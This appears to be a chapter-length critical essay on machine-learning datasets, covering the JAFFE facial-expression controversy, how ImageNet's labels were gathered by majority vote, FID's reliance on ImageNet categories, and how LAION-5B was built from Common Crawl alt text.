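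Lyons has a good counterexample on the number of emotions. Crawford and Paglen cite the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, a prominent critic of the theory that some expressions are universal. Barrett has run experiments with five expressions and a neutral face, and nobody concludes that she believes in only five emotions. Lyons also suggests that a set of posed faces Barrett distributes would have suited the essay better, because its pictures are labeled with emotion nouns and have no graded ratings.

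Some of the essay's wording, though, came from the dataset's makers or could have. Lyons objects to calling the volunteers "models", but one version of the dataset's web page, *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Database* by Lyons, Kamachi and Gyoba, describes "10 Japanese female models" and ratings on "6 emotion adjectives". Their paper also refers to the "emotional content" of the pictures. Its abstract suggests that a facial expression classifier would be possible, so the team had considered machine recognition even though it wasn't the purpose of the photographs.

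The ratings also don't remove the problem of categories as fully as Lyons implies. They allow mixtures, but only of the six given words, so a student who saw embarrassment in a face had no scale on which to record it. The team also excluded one of the ten women from its averages as an outlier, noting that her expressions "appeared to be difficult to interpret". That may have been sensible in a test of a perception model, but it excluded the woman whose faces fitted the scheme worst.

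### What Japanese and American viewers saw

In their notes, Crawford and Paglen trace JAFFE's categories to the psychologist Paul Ekman and to the idea that people in every culture have the same emotions and show them on their faces. JAFFE's makers had doubts about this from the start. Gyoba warned that Japanese viewers would not reliably recognize posed fear, as earlier studies had found. According to the paper, ratings reduced the difficulty of using Ekman's categories "in a different cultural context".

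Gyoba was right about fear. The word that observers rated highest matched the requested pose in 25% of the fear pictures, when guessing would give about 17%. Observers more often saw surprise or disgust. The match was 100% for the happy pictures, 97% for the sad and surprised ones, 90% for the disgusted ones and 80% for the angry ones. Both the posers and the observers were Japanese women, so the label could fail to match what observers saw even within the group that the dataset depicts.

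The makers and several colleagues later showed JAFFE pictures to Japanese and American participants. Lyons reports that 82% of the Japanese participants classified one anger pose as anger, compared with 34% of the Americans. For one disgust pose, the figures were 66% and 18%. He chose these two pictures as illustrations, so they don't give the average gap between the two groups. But they show that the viewer claim, that anyone would label an image the same way, can fail badly for a clear photograph of a face. American annotators who had only the photograph of the anger pose would probably have given it another label, and might have agreed with one another about it, even though the woman was posing anger.

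The makers had therefore measured the cultural differences that their critics implied they had ignored. The makers' results also support Crawford and Paglen's general argument better than anything in the essay's passage on JAFFE, where they infer disagreement from the categories without testing for it.

A later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), trained models to predict what people felt from their facial movements. Within a single country, the predictions correlated well with reported experience, at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. A model trained on Japanese participants reached 0.54 on Americans, but one trained on Americans reached only 0.01 on Japanese participants. The study thus found a measurable relationship between face and feeling, which Crawford and Paglen had called open to question, but it did not carry over reliably from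 one country to another.

Psychologists still disagree about how far facial expressions of emotion are universal. A review, *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (2026), reports mounting evidence against universal expressions for the six emotions. Lyons accepts that Ekman's views are contested but objects to treating them as discredited. He points out that Ekman allowed for any number of culturally variable expressions besides the six. At a workshop in 2000, Lyons had urged researchers in emotion-recognition software to re-examine the universality hypothesis.

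### Consent and the exhibitions

Lyons also objects to how Crawford and Paglen used the photographs. They displayed more than a hundred of them in their Milan exhibition, *Training Humans*, from September 2019 to February 2020. In January 2020, they showed some as looping animations at a Prada event at Maxim's restaurant in Paris. The women photographed had agreed to non-commercial scientific research, and neither they nor the dataset's makers had given permission for an art show.

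Paglen told The Art Newspaper (2019) that the Milan exhibition placed such images in a long tradition of "capturing people's images without their consent". That describes the scraped collections on display, but the women in JAFFE had consented to a particular use, and the exhibition went beyond it. Lyons calls this a double standard. The Prada foundation, which hosted the exhibition, maintained that the use was non-commercial scientific research. Lyons replied that visitors had to buy tickets and that the foundation sold a catalogue containing the pictures. Crawford said in an interview that people who found their faces in the exhibition could have them removed, but as Lyons points out, consent has to come beforehand.

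Photographs of the displays spread online. Getty Images offered one for sale that clearly showed the face of a JAFFE volunteer, who was by then a university dean. Lyons persuaded the agency to withdraw it.

Lyons is right about consent, but that doesn't settle whether Crawford and Paglen interpreted the pictures correctly. His objection does reveal a weakness in their method. By grouping scraped collections and laboratory photographs together as "training sets", they gave too little weight to a difference in origin that Lyons considers basic. With JAFFE, they could have found out who had agreed to what. The terms on JAFFE's official repository, *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Dataset* (1997), now explicitly forbid museum exhibitions, broadcasts and posting on the web, but allow up to ten sample images in scientific publications. These terms protect the women, but they also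 prevent critics from showing the pictures to a wider public.

### The journal version and Paglen's response

Lyons published his first reply in September 2020. Crawford and Paglen reprinted the essay almost unchanged in March 2021 for an art biennial in Liverpool, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in June. After Lyons complained, the publisher, Springer Nature, temporarily took the essay offline and opened an investigation.

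In November 2021, the journal published a correction notice, Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI*. According to the notice, the editor-in-chief removed a figure because of "copyright and consent concerns", and the journal also deleted the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose. The notice doesn't describe that sentence as false or mention any change to the list of implicit assertions. The article is still in the journal, and the deleted sentence was still on the essay's website in August 2026.

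Crawford and Paglen appear never to have published a detailed answer. The closest is a pair of tweets Paglen posted in September 2021, which Lyons (2021) describes in *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist*. Paglen called Lyons a harasser and a phrenologist, and said Lyons had prevented him from showing work and tried to "shut down" his publications. Lyons denied harassing anyone and said he had asked galleries only to take the JAFFE pictures off the internet. Most of what is known about their private exchanges comes from Lyons, who quotes nothing from Paglen about what JAFFE was for or what its labels mean.

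### A maker's claim and a user's claim

Lyons complains that Crawford and Paglen keep saying JAFFE implies something without saying what implies it. They could have given a better answer by pointing to some later uses of the pictures. The missing premise is in those uses, not in the makers' study. Each picture's file name contains a code for the requested pose, while the ratings and the warning about mixtures are in a separate text file. An engineer can train a network to output the codes without opening that file. An engineer who then calls the result emotion recognition is assuming that the pose label gives the emotion in the face.

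This difference between a maker's claim and a user's claim explains much of the dispute. A dataset's makers state their claims through its documentation and design, while users make a claim when they treat it as a fair test of some ability. JAFFE's makers used only Japanese women as posers and raters, said they did this to simplify the experiment, and named the dataset accordingly. That is unusually good practice by Haraway's test of saying where knowledge comes from, but people who downloaded the pictures were still free to make broader claims about them.

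Lyons took part in the first use of JAFFE for training. Zhengyou Zhang, a computer vision researcher who visited Lyons's institute in 1997, suggested training a neural network to classify the pictures, and they submitted the resulting paper to the same 1998 conference as the original study. Zhang wanted to claim that the network recognized expressions more accurately than people did, but Lyons vetoed the claim. The network had been trained on the pose labels, while the human observers had never been told which poses the team had requested. Pictures of the same women were also used for both training and testing, and a later study found much lower accuracy when the training and test pictures showed different people.

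Zhang's comparison also depended on treating the pose label as the right answer. Suppose a woman poses fear and most observers see surprise. A network that outputs "fear" has done better than the observers only if the picture shows fear because she was asked to pose it. That is close to the assumption Crawford and Paglen attributed to the dataset, but here it came from a user of the dataset, and one of its makers rejected it.

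JAFFE became a common benchmark for programs that classify expressions. By 2007, so many studies had used it this way that Lyons publicly warned that doing well on benchmarks was not the same as recognizing emotion. He accepts that uninformed users might mistake the labels for emotions, and he doubts that many of the engineers who use JAFFE have thought much about the psychology. Neither he nor Crawford and Paglen counted the papers that made this mistake, so its extent is unknown. Lyons also describes the typical study as an academic exercise that nobody could deploy, which would limit the harm.

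Crawford and Paglen's criticism is therefore wrong about why the team made JAFFE and mostly wrong about what the makers believed, but it fits users who treat the pose labels as the truth about a face. To show that researchers used the labels this way, Crawford and Paglen would have had to examine papers that used JAFFE. In their passage on it, they mention only that it is "widely used" in research on emotion and computing. Later descriptions can easily leave out the makers' caveats. An entry in a research-data catalogue, Zhu, Li and colleagues' *JAFFE* (2024), correctly gives the original scientific purpose, but describes the pictures as Japanese faces "each with a specific facial expression" and does not mention the ratings or the mixtures. It also tells readers to cite Zhu and colleagues for the dataset, not the people who made it.

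## How ImageNet was assembled, and what other dataset authors claim

JAFFE's makers could say that about 60 Japanese women, all students, had rated their photographs, but ImageNet's makers published almost nothing about the 49,000 people who labeled its images. In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, Denton, Hanna, Amironesei and colleagues (2021) asked why this omission had seemed acceptable. They concluded that ImageNet's makers treated all viewers as interchangeable and so presented one particular way of seeing as if it were everyone's.

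### From archaeology to genealogy

Denton and colleagues built on Crawford and Paglen's archaeology but thought it insufficient. They say archaeology exposes a dataset's hidden assumptions and implies that people can then remove the bias. This isn't quite fair to Crawford and Paglen, who doubted that anyone could remove the politics from a dataset. Denton and colleagues have a better reason for wanting another method: a list of assumptions doesn't explain how they came to seem natural. Researchers who use a dataset every day stop noticing that someone had to decide what went into it. Through genealogy, Denton and colleagues try to recover those decisions and the conditions that favoured them, such as cheap online labour, funding and the demands of academic publishing.

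Denton and colleagues analysed 15 texts using critical discourse analysis, which examines what texts take for granted, justify and leave out. Ten of the texts are by ImageNet's creators or report on them, and include papers, slides, recorded talks and a news article. The other five are by researchers who built on ImageNet or worked on related problems, such as the makers of MusicNet, a collection of annotated classical recordings. Denton and colleagues included nothing by the workers who labelled the images, mainly because such texts barely exist.

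*Bringing the People Back In* (2020), an earlier outline of the method, also proposed interviewing dataset creators and doing fieldwork in computer science laboratories. The ImageNet study relies only on texts, so it can show how the makers explained their choices in public, but not what they argued about beforehand.

### Search results, workers and votes

Fei-Fei Li joined Princeton's computer science faculty in 2007. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) reports that Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist at Princeton, told her about an abandoned plan to find one picture for every concept in WordNet. Li decided to collect many pictures for each concept instead. Senior colleagues advised her against it, and her applications for federal funding failed. Her team wrote programs that sent WordNet's terms to several search engines, took further pictures from sites such as Flickr, and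 gathered tens of thousands of candidates for each concept.

ImageNet's makers estimated that about 10% of the image search results were accurate. This fits the totals, since the people who checked the 160 million candidate images kept about 14 million.

The team first hired undergraduates, but Jia Deng, one of its members, calculated that the work would take them 19 years. The team then considered having an algorithm do much of the sorting, but gave up the idea because the labels could have been no better than the algorithm, and they wanted humans to set the "gold standard". Current teams that have a Qwen model write their captions accept that the captions can be no better than the model.

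The team hired 49,000 workers in 167 countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. A worker read a short definition of a concept and quickly judged, yes or no, whether each candidate picture showed it. The team gave workers no rules for interpreting pictures and paid them by the task, which rewarded speed. Several workers judged each picture without seeing each other's answers, and the team used the majority answer.

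Workers sometimes agreed on pictures that didn't match the definition. WordNet defines a "reformer" as an apparatus for producing richer fuel, but workers approved photographs of Pilates machines. The category "Parisian", defined as a native or resident of Paris, contains many pictures of Paris Hilton. In both cases, enough hurried workers made the same mistake to outvote anyone who had read the definition carefully.

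ImageNet's makers could have asked people for more than a yes or no. Smits and Wevers (2022), in *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments*, point to LabelMe, an earlier project that let people choose which part of a picture to describe and what words to use. They argue that later projects trained people to see like machines by giving them isolated pictures and fixed words and by monitoring their performance. LabelMe's approach would have preserved differences in how people name things, but the labels would have been harder to sort into categories.

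### What a majority vote removes

A small invented example shows what happens to a regional reading. Suppose the category is "breakfast" and a candidate picture shows mohinga, a fish and noodle soup that many people in Myanmar eat in the morning. One worker in five comes from a place where soup is a normal breakfast and answers yes. The others take it for lunch and answer no. If five workers drawn at random judge the picture and three must say yes, the chance that it gets in is

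$$P=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{5-k}\approx 0.058$$

A fifth of the workers would accept the picture, but a majority vote of five workers would include it only about 6% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen about 0.4% of the time. The finished category would show mostly toast and cereal, and if the makers published only the results, nobody could tell that the workers had disagreed.

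The same calculation is the reason for using majority votes. If each worker presses the wrong button a fifth of the time, five votes reduce the error rate from 20% to about 6%, and fifteen reduce it to 0.4%. But the procedure cannot distinguish a slip from a minority reading. ImageNet's makers required more agreement for difficult categories, which was a sensible precaution against slips, but it made minority readings most likely to be outvoted in the categories where people were most likely to have them.

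For "red fox", majority voting may have discarded no minority reading. How often it did so for other labels depends on how the votes divided, which makers of image datasets rarely report. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets and found statistical measures of agreement between annotators only for text. They recommend such measures for images too, but warn against aiming for a high score when a dataset is supposed to include different perspectives, because majority voting can systematically erase some groups' views.

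### "Not special"

Denton and colleagues trace this procedure to how Li talked about vision. In a 2012 talk, she noted that whole regions of the brain serve object recognition and that young children can recognize tens of thousands of categories without explicit teaching. She also described an experiment in which people could say what a photograph showed after seeing it for a fraction of a second. She read out one undergraduate's description and remarked, to laughter, that the student was "not special".

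Laid out in steps, the reasoning that Denton and colleagues find in such remarks and in the labelling procedure is as follows:

1. All people share an innate ability to recognize objects at a glance.
2. They will therefore see the same thing in a picture.
3. It doesn't matter who does the labelling, so the makers can choose workers for speed and cost.
4. If workers disagree, some of them have made a mistake, and a majority vote will correct it.
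5. The resulting labels are nobody's in particular and hold for everyone.

They call the result an instance of Haraway's god trick, the view that claims to see everything from nowhere.

The reasoning fails between steps 1 and 2. Two people with equally good eyesight can both pick out the bowl, the noodles and the spoon, but only one may call the meal breakfast. Li's experiment was about how quickly people take in a scene, so it doesn't show whether they would all name it alike. An engineer could answer that step 2 is uncontroversial for "red fox", because nearly everyone who knows the term would apply it to the same pictures. That is true of many ImageNet categories, and Denton and colleagues do not separate them from the categories where naming varies.

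A joke in a talk is also weak evidence of what Li believed. The procedure is better evidence because it treated workers as interchangeable, whatever its designers thought. ImageNet's makers did not publish which countries supplied the most workers, any other demographic information, or the rate of pay. They had thought about the workers as employees. In a 2010 slide deck, they asked whether they were "exploiting chained prisoners" and answered with survey figures indicating that most people on the platform had full-time jobs and wanted extra cash. They published no comparable information about the workers as viewers of the images.

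The same assumption affected the well-known claim that computers had become better than humans at recognizing images. Smits and Wevers point out that the usual figure for human error on ImageNet, 5.1%, came from a test of two people on 1,500 images. Crowd workers' votes had also helped determine the correct answers, so some of the measured human error may have been disagreement with other humans.

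### Whose gaze?

Denton and colleagues add that the particular view in ImageNet largely reflects "a white, Western, male gaze". They give four examples from earlier critics: ImageNet shows trout as anglers' trophies and lobsters as food, and it links sports to men and bikinis to women.

Discourse analysis cannot establish that the pictures match a particular group's way of looking, because it shows only how the makers talked about pictures and viewers. The missing demographics are also a problem for the critics, who cannot say that the workers were white, Western or male without knowing who they were. The figure of 167 countries doesn't show the opposite either, since a handful of countries could have supplied nearly all the workers.

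The four examples also do not all point to the same gaze. A trout held up for the camera reflects a sport fisher's position, and a lobster on a plate reflects that of someone who eats lobster rather than someone who catches or studies it. Neither implies a race or a sex. "Bikini" is better evidence of a male gaze, because Prabhu and Birhane found pornographic and voyeuristic pictures in that category. The survey by Paullada and colleagues supports "Western", at least for the origin of the pictures in object recognition datasets. The evidence for "white" is that few people in ImageNet's person categories have dark skin, but this describes the people in the pictures rather than whoever is looking at them.

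In *Lines of Sight*, Hanna and colleagues argue that ImageNet inherited assumptions from the search engines that supplied its images. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that search engines associated "beauty" with white women and "professor" with white men. Their argument is plausible because workers could only accept or reject the images the search engines returned, so even a representative workforce could not have added a missing picture. But the article doesn't compare ImageNet's pictures with the search results of the time. Its examples are also mostly searches for people, and the person branch held only about 8% of ImageNet's images.

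Researchers could test the claim by showing a sample of accepted and rejected candidate images to people whose region and sex they know, and counting how many decisions each group would reverse. Until someone does so, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that ImageNet's makers used a procedure that would have hidden differences between groups of viewers, and that they presented the result as a map of the "entire world of objects".

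It is easier to show that ImageNet's view belongs to a particular time, because anyone can check this without knowing who the workers were. Most of its pictures came from Flickr, according to Smits and Wevers. Users uploaded 4.3 million images a day to the site in 2010, but many later moved to Instagram and Snapchat. ImageNet still has a category for the iPod. Smits and Wevers say scholars have paid almost no attention to this temporal bias.

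They also think that Crawford and Paglen overestimate how deliberate the politics of such datasets is and underestimate the chaos involved. ImageNet's makers chose the 1,000 competition categories at random and then removed by hand those that seemed too obscure, so it is unlikely that anyone designed the list to express a worldview. The list still isn't neutral, because a random sample of concepts from an English dictionary reflects that dictionary, and what seems obscure depends on where a person lives.

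### Is ImageNet typical?

Denton and colleagues chose ImageNet because it was exceptionally influential, and they praise its makers for documenting their work better than most. Neither its influence nor its documentation is a reason to expect other datasets to resemble it.

Smits and Wevers compared ImageNet with five other prominent datasets and found that their makers had chosen categories just as haphazardly. The makers of Caltech 101 flipped through a dictionary. For MS COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes, researchers combined existing lists and asked several children aged 4 to 8 to name the objects they regularly saw. The researchers then scored each category from 1 to 5 for how common, useful and distinctive it seemed, and dropped those for which they could not easily find more than 5,000 pictures. Li had used the child as an example of natural, untaught vision, but what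 a child regularly sees depends on the child's home.

PASCAL VOC, another of the six, uses Flickr photographs that its makers called "very unbiased" because computer vision researchers had neither taken nor selected them. This is a modest claim to neutrality, since it replaces one source of bias, the researchers' own taste, with another, the habits of Flickr's users.

Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, looked at the field more broadly. They listed 487 computer vision datasets and sampled 113 of them, which their makers had described in 114 publications. They coded 95 variables about how the authors collected, annotated and presented their data, and then read the publications for recurring themes. They concluded that dataset authors favour four values at the expense of four others:

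| Favoured | Neglected | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Care | Authors stress fast, cheap collection over slow attention to the data and the people involved. |
| Universality | Contextuality | They aim to cover the visual world, not a particular place or purpose. |
| Impartiality | Positionality | They present labels as objective and don't say whose perspective the labels reflect. |
| Model work | Data work | They give new algorithms more space and credit than the dataset. |

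ImageNet's makers openly claimed universality in 2009, promising "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". They said nothing about the workers, which was also normal. Only five of the 63 sampled datasets that used human annotators included information about the annotators' demographics.

The count of five in 63 is stronger evidence than the list of values. It is easy to check whether a publication gives the annotators' demographics, but deciding that an author values impartiality takes judgment, and Scheuerman and colleagues calculated no formal score for how well their coders agreed. They also found counterexamples, so the four values are only tendencies. Hanna and Denton also worked on the ImageNet genealogy, so the two studies are not independent. As Harding would point out, agreement between them cannot reveal an assumption that both share.

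Zhao and colleagues, most of whom worked at Sony AI, provide a partial check. From papers at major conferences up to September 2022, they selected datasets whose authors presented them as more diverse. These authors had more reason than most to think carefully about whom and what their data covered. Yet only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit justification of the need for diverse data, and only 56.3% came with details of quality control. Of 21 datasets sampled from the real world, 13 lacked information about where, when and by whom the data were captured.

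Some of these omissions are due to limited space. Only 40 of the 135 papers had a dataset as their main contribution, and the rest also had to describe a new model, task or algorithm. This explains why a particular author left something out, but it also supports the finding that the field values models over data.

"Diversity" had no fixed meaning. Two dataset papers claimed to offer diverse weather, but one dataset had nine weather categories and the other had three. The paper on the second, a collection of crowd photographs called JHU-Crowd, also argued that its large number of images "results in increased diversity". Zhao and colleagues reject this inference because a larger sample from the same source can contain more of the same kinds of images.

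"Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It" recommends treating diversity as social scientists treat an abstract quantity such as intelligence. A dataset's makers should define it, choose an observable measure of it, and check that the measure is repeatable and tracks what they defined. The paper applies this to Segment Anything, a 2023 dataset of 11 million photographs. The dataset's makers clearly defined diversity as variety in countries, in those countries' income levels, and in the size, shape and number of objects. They inferred each country from place names in the captions, using a program that could confuse the US state of Georgia with the country. They did not disclose the photographers' instructions. Outsiders can therefore check much of the coverage claim but can't tell what the photographers thought was worth showing.

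Some dataset authors make narrower claims. Zhao and colleagues cite a dataset by Rojas and colleagues, who employed photographers in 63 countries because earlier collections had favoured America and Europe, which had made classifiers less accurate elsewhere. The claim to fill this gap can be tested, unlike a claim that a dataset is simply "diverse", though it still doesn't tell us whose categories the pictures illustrate.

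Zhao and colleagues distinguish five meanings of diversity, including variety in content, in the people depicted and in the annotators' backgrounds. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) adopts this list and explicitly limits itself to content and demographics. Zhao and colleagues asked for such choices to be stated. This one leaves out the annotators, about whom ImageNet's makers also said little.

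### A score for generated images

ImageNet can influence an image generator that never learned from its labels. Researchers often judge generators by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares a set of generated images with a reference set of real ones. Both sets pass through Inception-v3, a neural network that Google researchers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 competition categories. The network turns each image into 2,048 numbers just before it chooses a category, and FID uses those numbers:

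$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

$\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average lists of numbers for the real and generated images, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the numbers vary together within each set. A lower score is better. With only one number per image, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose this number were higher for portraits with neckties, and averaged 0.5 for the real portraits but 0.2 for the generated ones. The gap would add 0.09 to the score, and the generator could close it by drawing more ties, without improving its faces.

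In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in practice. They mapped which parts of a portrait most influenced the score and found that it often depended more on objects from ImageNet's categories, such as hats and ties, than on the face, for which the competition has no category. They then selected images from an existing generator so that the network's top-ranked categories matched those of the real photographs more closely. This improved FID substantially, although the images were no more realistic.

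The score therefore gives extra weight to the distinctions that ImageNet's categories require. The competition list includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the network had to learn fine differences between muzzles and coats. Its training did not similarly require it to distinguish regional styles of embroidery, for example, so a generator that blurs them might score only slightly worse. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did not test cultural objects, so this is a prediction.

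Researchers still routinely reported FID in 2025, especially for models that generate pictures by ImageNet category, and they have a reason to keep using it in 2026 because they can compare new scores with years of earlier ones. Makers of large text-to-image models rely more on tests of whether a picture follows its prompt and on people's choices between pictures. Researchers normally use FID to test models rather than train them, so it affects the pictures mainly by helping researchers decide which designs to keep.

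FID scores depend on the reference set as much as on the network. A generator scores better when its images resemble that set, including its skews. If two-thirds of the people in the reference photographs are men, a generator that draws men and women equally often can get a worse score than one that reproduces the imbalance.

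## LAION-5B and the captions of the commercial web

ImageNet affects image generators mostly through the tests that researchers run on them, whereas LAION-5B supplied training images and captions for some of them. LAION, a German non-profit, released the dataset in March 2022. It lists the web addresses of 5.85 billion images, each paired with a caption. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. *Models All The Way Down*, a 2024 online investigation by Buschek and Thorp, reports that Midjourney was too.

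ImageNet's makers paid people to check its pictures, whereas LAION's unpaid volunteers wrote software to select the pairs of images and captions. Each caption came from whoever had put the picture on a web page, and few of those people can have expected their words to end up in a dataset.

### From a shop's page to the dataset

One of the pairs that Buschek and Thorp reproduce is captioned "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear" ("sunnies" is Australian slang for sunglasses). Somebody, presumably at the shop, typed the caption as alt text for a web page.

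To reach LAION, that page first had to be in Common Crawl, an archive that a small Californian non-profit has been building since 2008. Its crawler saves the code of about three billion pages at a time but rarely saves pictures, so it would have stored only the address and alt text of the sunglasses photograph.

In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe the next steps. Their program searched the archived code and selected only images with alt text. Google's language detector, CLD3, sorted the texts into English, other languages and unclear cases. About 300 cheap rented computers then downloaded the images. The program dropped any image-text pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with repeated web addresses.

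CLIP then scored how well each picture matched its text. English pairs needed a score of at least 0.28, and the other pairs, scored by a multilingual version of CLIP, needed at least 0.26. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. For each surviving pair, the team recorded the address, caption, dimensions and score. It also estimated how likely the picture was to be watermarked or pornographic, and no step required a person to look at the pictures.

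### Which pages Common Crawl collects

LAION had no say in which pages were in the archive. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer and searched years of its public mailing list. He found that since 2017 it has chosen pages mostly by harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a domain from all the others:

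$$H(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}\frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

Here $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from domain $y$ to domain $x$. If 100 domains link directly to a shop and another 1,000 reach it in two steps, they add 100 + 500 = 600 to its score. If 5 domains link directly to a village museum and another 40 reach it in two steps, they add 5 + 20 = 25. The shop is more likely to enter the crawl, and the crawler will fetch more of its pages. Common Crawl's staff prefer this measure because it lets in less spam than the alternatives. Baack objects that it also makes the crawl less likely to include pages from digitally marginalized communities.

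English has a further advantage because the crawler runs on computers in the United States, and multilingual sites tend to send it the English version. Facebook and other large social networks have long blocked the crawler. The New York Times and a growing number of other publishers now also block it to keep their work out of AI training.

Schuhmann and colleagues nevertheless write in their datasheet that Common Crawl "contains almost all websites". Common Crawl's own engineer told Baack that the idea that the archive holds the entire web is "absolutely not true". He called the crawl "reasonably representative", but he and the director admit that they don't know how large the web is, so it is hard to see how anyone could check that claim.

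### Who writes alt text, and why

Alt text stands in for a picture when a browser can't display it, and screen readers read it aloud to blind people. According to Buschek and Thorp, fewer than 40% of images on the web have any. Ordinary people's pictures seem especially likely to lack it. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, cite a study that found alt text in only 0.1% of 9.2 million tweets, though many of those tweets presumably had no picture. A family photograph on a social network was unlikely to reach LAION-5B, because the network might block the crawler and the family had probably written no alt text.

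Sites with a lot of alt text usually have a reason to produce it. Buschek and Thorp counted the pairs from three of the best-represented ones:

| Site | Pairs | Share of LAION-5B | Where the alt text comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | nearly 155 million | 2.6% | Users write it because the site turns it into the visible caption |
| Shopify | 140 million | 2.4% | Shop owners write it to rank higher in search results |
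| SlidePlayer | 72 million | 1.2% | The site seems to fill it in automatically with the text of each slide |

Buschek and Thorp conclude that LAION-5B contains less about how humans see the world than about how search engines see it. This is slightly overstated, because a seller who wants to rank highly has to guess what customers will type. The caption "heart shaped sunnies" therefore also reflects what people shopping for sunglasses call them. But such captions leave out whatever nobody would search for, like the wearer's expression.

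The three sites are also less alike than the argument suggests, since only Shopify consists of shops. Together they supply about one pair in sixteen, too few to show what the rest of the dataset is like. Schuhmann and colleagues' appendix has a more useful sample of twelve captions drawn at random, four from each language group. Eight name something people buy, including a running shoe, an angle grinder, a spiral notebook and a Peugeot. The other four are a headline about a pop singer's break-up, news of a Romanian bishop, a Polish wedding portrait and the words "Europe, Italy". Twelve captions are too few to estimate a percentage, but they make it unlikely that commerce is a small part of the dataset.

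### What the threshold decides

Buschek and Thorp counted 937,489,831 pairs, 16% of the dataset, that passed the CLIP threshold by no more than 0.01. If LAION's volunteers had set the threshold 0.01 higher, they would have excluded these pairs.

A small change in the threshold greatly changes the size of the dataset, but it may not change the kind of content in it. If the pairs scoring between 0.28 and 0.29 resemble those above them, a stricter filter would have produced a smaller dataset with the same standpoint. Buschek and Thorp report no comparison of the two groups, although LAION's table lists every pair's score.

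The content does change at the highest scores. Only 22,645 pairs score above 0.5. Among pairs above 0.46, most of the pictures contain writing that matches the caption. A SlidePlayer image, which is a slide captioned with its own text, therefore tends to score higher than a photograph with no writing in it.

Accounts differ on how LAION chose the threshold, though both could be true. Buschek and Thorp say that the team trained a model on samples of the data and compared it with benchmarks such as ImageNet. If so, ImageNet's categories influenced which web captions counted as good enough. In *LAION-5B*, the announcement of the dataset, Beaumont (2022) attributes the choice to "human inspection" of test results but does not say who inspected them.

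A true caption can also score lower than a false one. LAION-400M, a 2021 predecessor with about 414 million pairs, discarded pairs that scored below 0.3. Birhane and colleagues wrote two captions for a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The accurate one, which called it a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag, scored 0.28, so the filter would have discarded it. The sexist one, which described a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit with the flag, scored 0.31 and would have passed.

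They blame gender bias in CLIP. However, the second caption also mentions the smile and the orange suit, which are in the picture and could have raised its score. Changing only the word "astronaut" to "housewife" would have distinguished between the two explanations.

### Does English outweigh every other language?

Buschek and Thorp write that models trained on LAION-5B value English more than all the other languages combined. LAION's own labels barely support this. LAION labeled 2.32 billion pairs as English, 2.26 billion as other languages and 1.27 billion as neither because its detector could not identify the language reliably. English pairs make up 40% of the dataset and outnumber those in other languages by about 60 million, or 1% of the total.

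The labels are also unreliable. The detector classified 34,270,773 captions as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers, but Buschek and Thorp found that most of them were in English or another language. These captions accompany about one in 171 images in the dataset, not one in 114 as Buschek and Thorp write; 114 is the number of captions per speaker. A low error rate could explain the total, since mistaking 1.5% of the English captions for Luxembourgish would produce 34 million of them.

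High counts for small languages are therefore suspect, including Buschek and Thorp's figure of seven captions for every Icelandic speaker. Low counts are more believable. Buschek and Thorp found one Swahili caption for every 35 speakers, and Beaumont lists 143 million Chinese captions, fewer than one for every seven speakers.

Correcting the errors would probably strengthen the claim about English. Schuhmann and colleagues say that the undetected group mostly holds short texts such as the names of products and places, and all four of their sample captions from it are in English. If at least 48% of that group is English, English makes up more than half of the dataset. Stable Diffusion's training data was probably more heavily English, because its makers used the English subset, along with selections of high-resolution and "aesthetic" images.

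However, a caption's language isn't a reliable sign of whose culture the picture shows. A textile shop in Jaipur may well caption its photos in English to reach foreign customers.

### Offensive captions and the size of the dataset

People who build large datasets often expect scale to make up for poor data, a belief Birhane and colleagues call "scale beats noise". The phrase can mean that wrong captions average out during training, or that a bigger collection contains a smaller share of harmful ones. Google researchers, for example, trained ALIGN on over a billion pairs of images and alt text without the expensive filtering that had limited the size of earlier collections.

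Their 2021 audit examined the contents of the larger LAION-400M. They typed harmless words into LAION's search page, including "Asian", "Nigerian" and the Spanish word for grandmother, and got pornography. The search software might have been responsible, so they also counted captions directly. They found 34,516 image-caption pairs with the caption word "Desi", which South Asians use for themselves. In 34.1% of these pairs, the caption or web address contained a term from a short list that included "porn", "sex" and "hot". The share was 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "Nun".

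These percentages may be too high. If the check also matched parts of words, "hot" would have flagged every caption containing "photo" or "hotel". LAION's own tag marked only 164 of the 11,782 suspicious "Desi" pairs as unsafe and another 2,291 as uncertain, so either the tag missed many unsafe pairs or the word list flagged many harmless ones. The pictures on the search page suggest that the tag missed at least some.

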